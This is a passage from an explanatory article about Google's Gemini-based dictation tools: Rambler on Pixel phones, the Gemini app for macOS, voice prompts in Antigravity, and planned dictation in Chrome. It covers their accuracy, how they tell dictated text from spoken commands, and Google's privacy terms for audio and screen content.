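His main complaint was that he could no longer send messages by voice. With the older voice typing on Pixel phones, he could say "send", but with Rambler he has to touch the screen. That is trivial for most people, but it can make the feature unusable for someone who can't reach the phone. Hughes could switch back to the standard voice typing, but he would lose Rambler's better text.

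*I wrote and edited this article with Pixel 11's 'Rambler' dictation feature*, from Tom's Guide, describes a harder test, in which the reviewer dictated and edited a whole article in Google Docs. Rambler transcribed most of it clearly and punctuated it well, but it wrote "are there" for "other" and "asking for it" for "asking of it", which the reviewer put down to his accent.

The spoken edits went badly. One of them erased several paragraphs, and the reviewer didn't notice for some time. He recovered the text with the undo command in Google Docs, but thought he could have lost about an hour's work.

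He never found out why it happened. A likely contributor is that Rambler has to decide whether each phrase is text to type or an instruction to follow. "Take out the last part" might be a request to the keyboard or a sentence in an email to a colleague. Mistaking a sentence for an instruction is much more harmful than misspelling a word, and the word error rate doesn't measure that kind of mistake.

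The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Hughes mostly dictated short messages, which he could check at a glance before sending. The Tom's Guide reviewer also thought Rambler was better suited to short pieces of text, and both men wanted a live preview. I'd give more weight to these points of agreement than to either man's overall verdict, because each review covers only one voice and one phone.

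Both reviewers preferred Rambler to Apple's dictation. Hughes compared it with Apple's Voice Control and a test version of iOS 27, and found it clearly better at handling hesitations and false starts. He still rated Voice Control highly for pressing buttons and moving around the phone. He described Rambler as a similar idea to Aqua Voice, a dictation app he had reviewed the year before, but built into the phone's keyboard. Neither reviewer gave the same recording to two products, so their preferences, though informed, can't show how large the differences are.

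Price is another drawback. When Hughes wrote, Rambler required a phone from the Pixel 11 series, which started at £879 in the UK.

### From a spoken request to an email on a Mac

On a Mac, the user holds down the Fn key and speaks, and the edited text appears at the cursor in any program. Google introduced this feature on 29 July 2026, four weeks before it announced the model. So far it works only in English, but Google has promised more languages.

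The app takes dictation by default and can carry out spoken requests only if the user turns on a setting called Gemini reasoning, which lets it use what is on the screen. Friedman and Zhou (2026), in *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities*, give the example of a dog owner who has files from the vet and needs to tell a kennel about the dog's health.

The owner highlights the files, holds Fn, and asks Gemini to read them and summarise the dog's medical history in an email to the kennel. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini for macOS rolling out voice control and Gboard Rambler-level transcription* (2026), a small floating panel with a waveform shows that the app is listening.

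Transcribe can turn the request into text, but it can't do the rest of the job alone, so it uses a function call. This is a short, structured message in which a model names a task and the material needed for it. Other software reads the message and runs the task. Google hasn't published the messages its app uses, but one for this request might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Summarise files |
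| Files | The highlighted vet records |
| Subject | The dog's medical history |
| Format | An email to the kennel |

Another Gemini model then reads the files and writes the email, and the app puts the text into the program the owner is using. Friedman and Zhou don't explain where the draft goes if the files are in one window and the email is in another. They don't say that the app sends the email, so the owner presumably reads it and sends it.

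The email is worth reading carefully, because it could leave out an allergy even if the transcript of the request is perfect. A different model wrote the summary, so a low word error rate is evidence only that the transcription is accurate.

Like Rambler, the app has to tell dictated text from instructions. "Turn these notes into an executive summary" is one of Google's sample commands, but a manager might also dictate that sentence in a message to an assistant. Leaving Gemini reasoning off should avoid the confusion, since the app then only takes dictation.

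Google's examples also include rewriting highlighted text and making a dark version of an illustration. These examples show what the app is meant to do, and 9to5Google described the features without testing them, so there is less evidence about the Mac app than about Rambler. McNeal reported that Google expects to add function calls to the API soon, which would let outside developers build similar features.

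### Names on the screen in Antigravity

Antigravity is Google's tool for writing software with AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps. Developers can type instructions to an agent. 9to5Google reported on launch day that they can also speak them using the microphone in the prompt box.

Ordinary dictation is bad at this because programmers' names for things rarely follow normal spelling. Suppose a developer says "fix the auth handler test", referring to a file called `authHandler.test.ts`. The sound doesn't indicate the capital letter, the full stops or the missing spaces. If the file is open on the screen, the model can copy the name exactly.

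Google says Transcribe combines the spoken words with the screen's content and the chat history, if the user gives permission. This helps it recognise file names, words in open documents and "agent thoughts", the notes an agent writes as it works. The chat history could help when a name is no longer visible, for instance if the user discussed a file earlier and has since closed it.

The effect resembles a custom vocabulary that updates whenever the developer opens a file, though Google hasn't said whether it works that way internally. The idea is plausible, but Google hasn't published error rates with and without the screen content, so its claim of "pinpoint transcription accuracy" is only advertising so far.

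Giving the tool access to the screen also poses a privacy risk, because a programmer's screen may show passwords, customers' details or an employer's unpublished code. Google mentions the permission in its launch post but doesn't specify whether the tool sends a picture of the screen or only some of the text, or how long Google keeps the data.

### Docs, Gmail and the longer list of products

McNeal listed five products that Google didn't. Two of them, Search Live and Gemini Live, are for spoken conversation, which needs a model that can reply. They fit much better with the two conversational models from Google's advance briefing than with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe.

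The longer list is right about Docs, Keep and Gmail in the sense that people can dictate into them, but that doesn't mean Google has built Transcribe into them. Rambler is part of a keyboard, so it works in all three on a suitable phone, and the Tom's Guide reviewer used it in Docs. The Mac app can also type into them.

Docs has its own voice typing button, but as of April 2025, Google's *Type & edit with your voice* said that the web browser decides how to process the speech and then sends the text to Docs. If that is still true, a new speech model in Chrome could change dictation in Docs without any change to Docs itself.

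### What Google has announced for Chrome

Google announced dictation for Chrome in a single sentence under the words "coming soon". The company says people will be able to "talk to type in any web field", for example to dictate replies, draft posts or give instructions to Gemini in Chrome, the browser's built-in assistant. Google did not give a release date, list the supported languages or operating systems, or say whether users will need a Google account or a subscription.

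Google doesn't appear to have announced a launch by early December 2026. Some users may already have the feature, since browser makers often turn on new functions for a small share of users first. But it is reasonable to treat it as unreleased when choosing a dictation tool today.

The clearest sign that Google was working on dictation for Chrome came in July, when Dinsan (2026) reported in *New Chromium Flag Hints At Voice Typing Coming To Desktop Chrome* that a Google engineer had added a "Dictation" switch to the browser's code. The switch was for Windows, macOS, Linux and ChromeOS, the system on Chromebook laptops, but it didn't yet do anything in a released version.

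Dinsan took the switch's expiry date, no earlier than Chrome 156, as a hint that any launch was at least several months away. I don't think the date supports that, because it limits how long the switch stays in the code. Google could launch the feature earlier, extend the date or drop the project. On the release schedule Dinsan describes, Chrome would have reached version 156 in about late October, so the date is little evidence of the feature's status in December.

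It is also unclear whether this switch belongs to the Transcribe project. Dinsan expected it to bring the existing Chromebook dictation, which uses an older speech engine, to other computers. DoNews' *Chrome正开发独立语音输入功能* (2026), a Chinese news brief from the same month, describes something closer to what Google later announced. In a test on Windows 11, users could right-click a text field to open a floating panel, dictate, and give commands to edit the text. According to the brief, Chrome sends the speech and information about the current web page to Google's servers. The brief carries a notice that an AI model wrote it, so its details need confirmation.

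*Google is preparing support for Gemini voice input on Chrome for Android* (K, 2026) reported in late September that Chrome Canary, the most experimental version of the browser, had gained a switch and a microphone permission for a different feature, talking to Gemini, though neither worked yet. Speaking a question to the assistant is only one of the uses Google promised, and it wouldn't help someone fill in a form on a web page.

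In June, Google (2026) listed Gemini in Chrome as available on all Workspace business plans and to people with personal Google accounts, but this gives little indication of who will get dictation. Voice instructions to Gemini will presumably follow the same rules, but plain dictation might not, because typing into a web page doesn't require signing in to Google.

### Dictation that computers already have

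Most people can already dictate into any web page. Voice typing in Windows 11 works in any text field, including those in a browser. Digital Citizen's *How to type using your voice in Windows 11* tested it in Google Docs, in Chrome and other browsers, and counted 46 supported languages. Chromebooks have had dictation for years, and their users press Search and D together to speak into any editable field.

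| Tool | Where it types | Where it processes speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chromebook dictation | Any editable field | On the device |
| Windows 11 voice typing | Any text field | Needs an internet connection |
| Rambler | Any Android app, through Gboard | Google's servers, or the phone when offline |
| Gemini app on macOS | Any window | Not stated at launch |
| Planned Chrome dictation | Any web field | Not stated in the announcement |

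According to Dinsan, Chrome has no general dictation button outside Chromebooks. A built-in one would be most useful to people whose operating system has no suitable dictation tool, such as some Linux users. On Windows or a Mac, the appeal would be Transcribe's editing. The Chromebook tool responds to fixed commands such as "delete last word", while Transcribe also acts on corrections made in ordinary speech.

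Google is also improving the older technology. Pal (2026) reported in July, in *Chrome is getting better at understanding the breaks and punctations*, that a test version of Chrome could add commas and full stops to dictated text without the speaker naming them. A user who only wants automatic punctuation may therefore not need Transcribe.

Chromebooks' current dictation turns speech into text on the laptop itself. If Chrome's new tool runs on Google's servers, as Rambler normally does, it will need an internet connection and send audio off the device, which could be a step back for Chromebook owners in that respect.

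### What Google keeps

Google makes its firmest privacy promise about Rambler. It says in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* that it uses the audio only to transcribe in real time and doesn't store it. According to El.kz's *Google adds Gemini-powered dictation to Gboard*, Google made the same commitment at a press briefing in May and said Gboard would clearly show when Rambler is on.

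The promise covers the audio of the user's voice but doesn't mention the transcribed text, which for most purposes is just as private. A message about a medical appointment, for example, reveals the same thing to Google as a recording or as text. The Rambler Dictionary is also designed to store some words, though Android Authority couldn't tell from the test version how it would learn them.

It is unclear whether Google trains its models on Rambler's audio, because a company can learn from a recording without storing it. In 2024, Google's help page for Gboard described a method called ephemeral learning, in which a training program may learn from the audio while the keyboard transcribes it. Google deletes the audio from short-term memory within minutes and never stores it on a server. Users can't turn off ephemeral learning.

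Applying ephemeral learning to Rambler would be consistent with Google's statement that it doesn't store audio, but not with its statement that it uses audio *only* to transcribe. Taken literally, the second statement rules out training on Rambler's audio. However, the help page covers Gboard's voice typing in general and is older than Rambler, so it would help users if Google stated directly which rule applies.

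Two other kinds of learning are optional. In *Learn how Gboard gets better*, Google invites users to donate short recordings of their speech, usually up to 15 seconds, and says it keeps them for no more than 18 months. Fifteen seconds is about 37 words at a normal speaking pace, enough for a full name and address. The second, federated learning, is on by default, but users can turn it off. The phone learns from what a person types and says, then sends Google what it has learned, but not the text itself. These terms also cover Gboard as a whole and don't name Rambler.

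The Mac app's launch post contains no comparable promise. Friedman and Zhou explain that the app uses the screen's content only after the user turns on Gemini reasoning, but not whether it captures the whole screen, one window or just the highlighted item. They also don't say how long Google keeps the audio or screen content, or whether it uses them for training. The earlier promise was about Rambler, so a Mac user shouldn't assume it applies to the Mac app. This may not matter much for the vet's files, but someone who works with patients' records or legal papers should get an answer from Google, or from their employer's agreement with it, before turning on Gemini reasoning.
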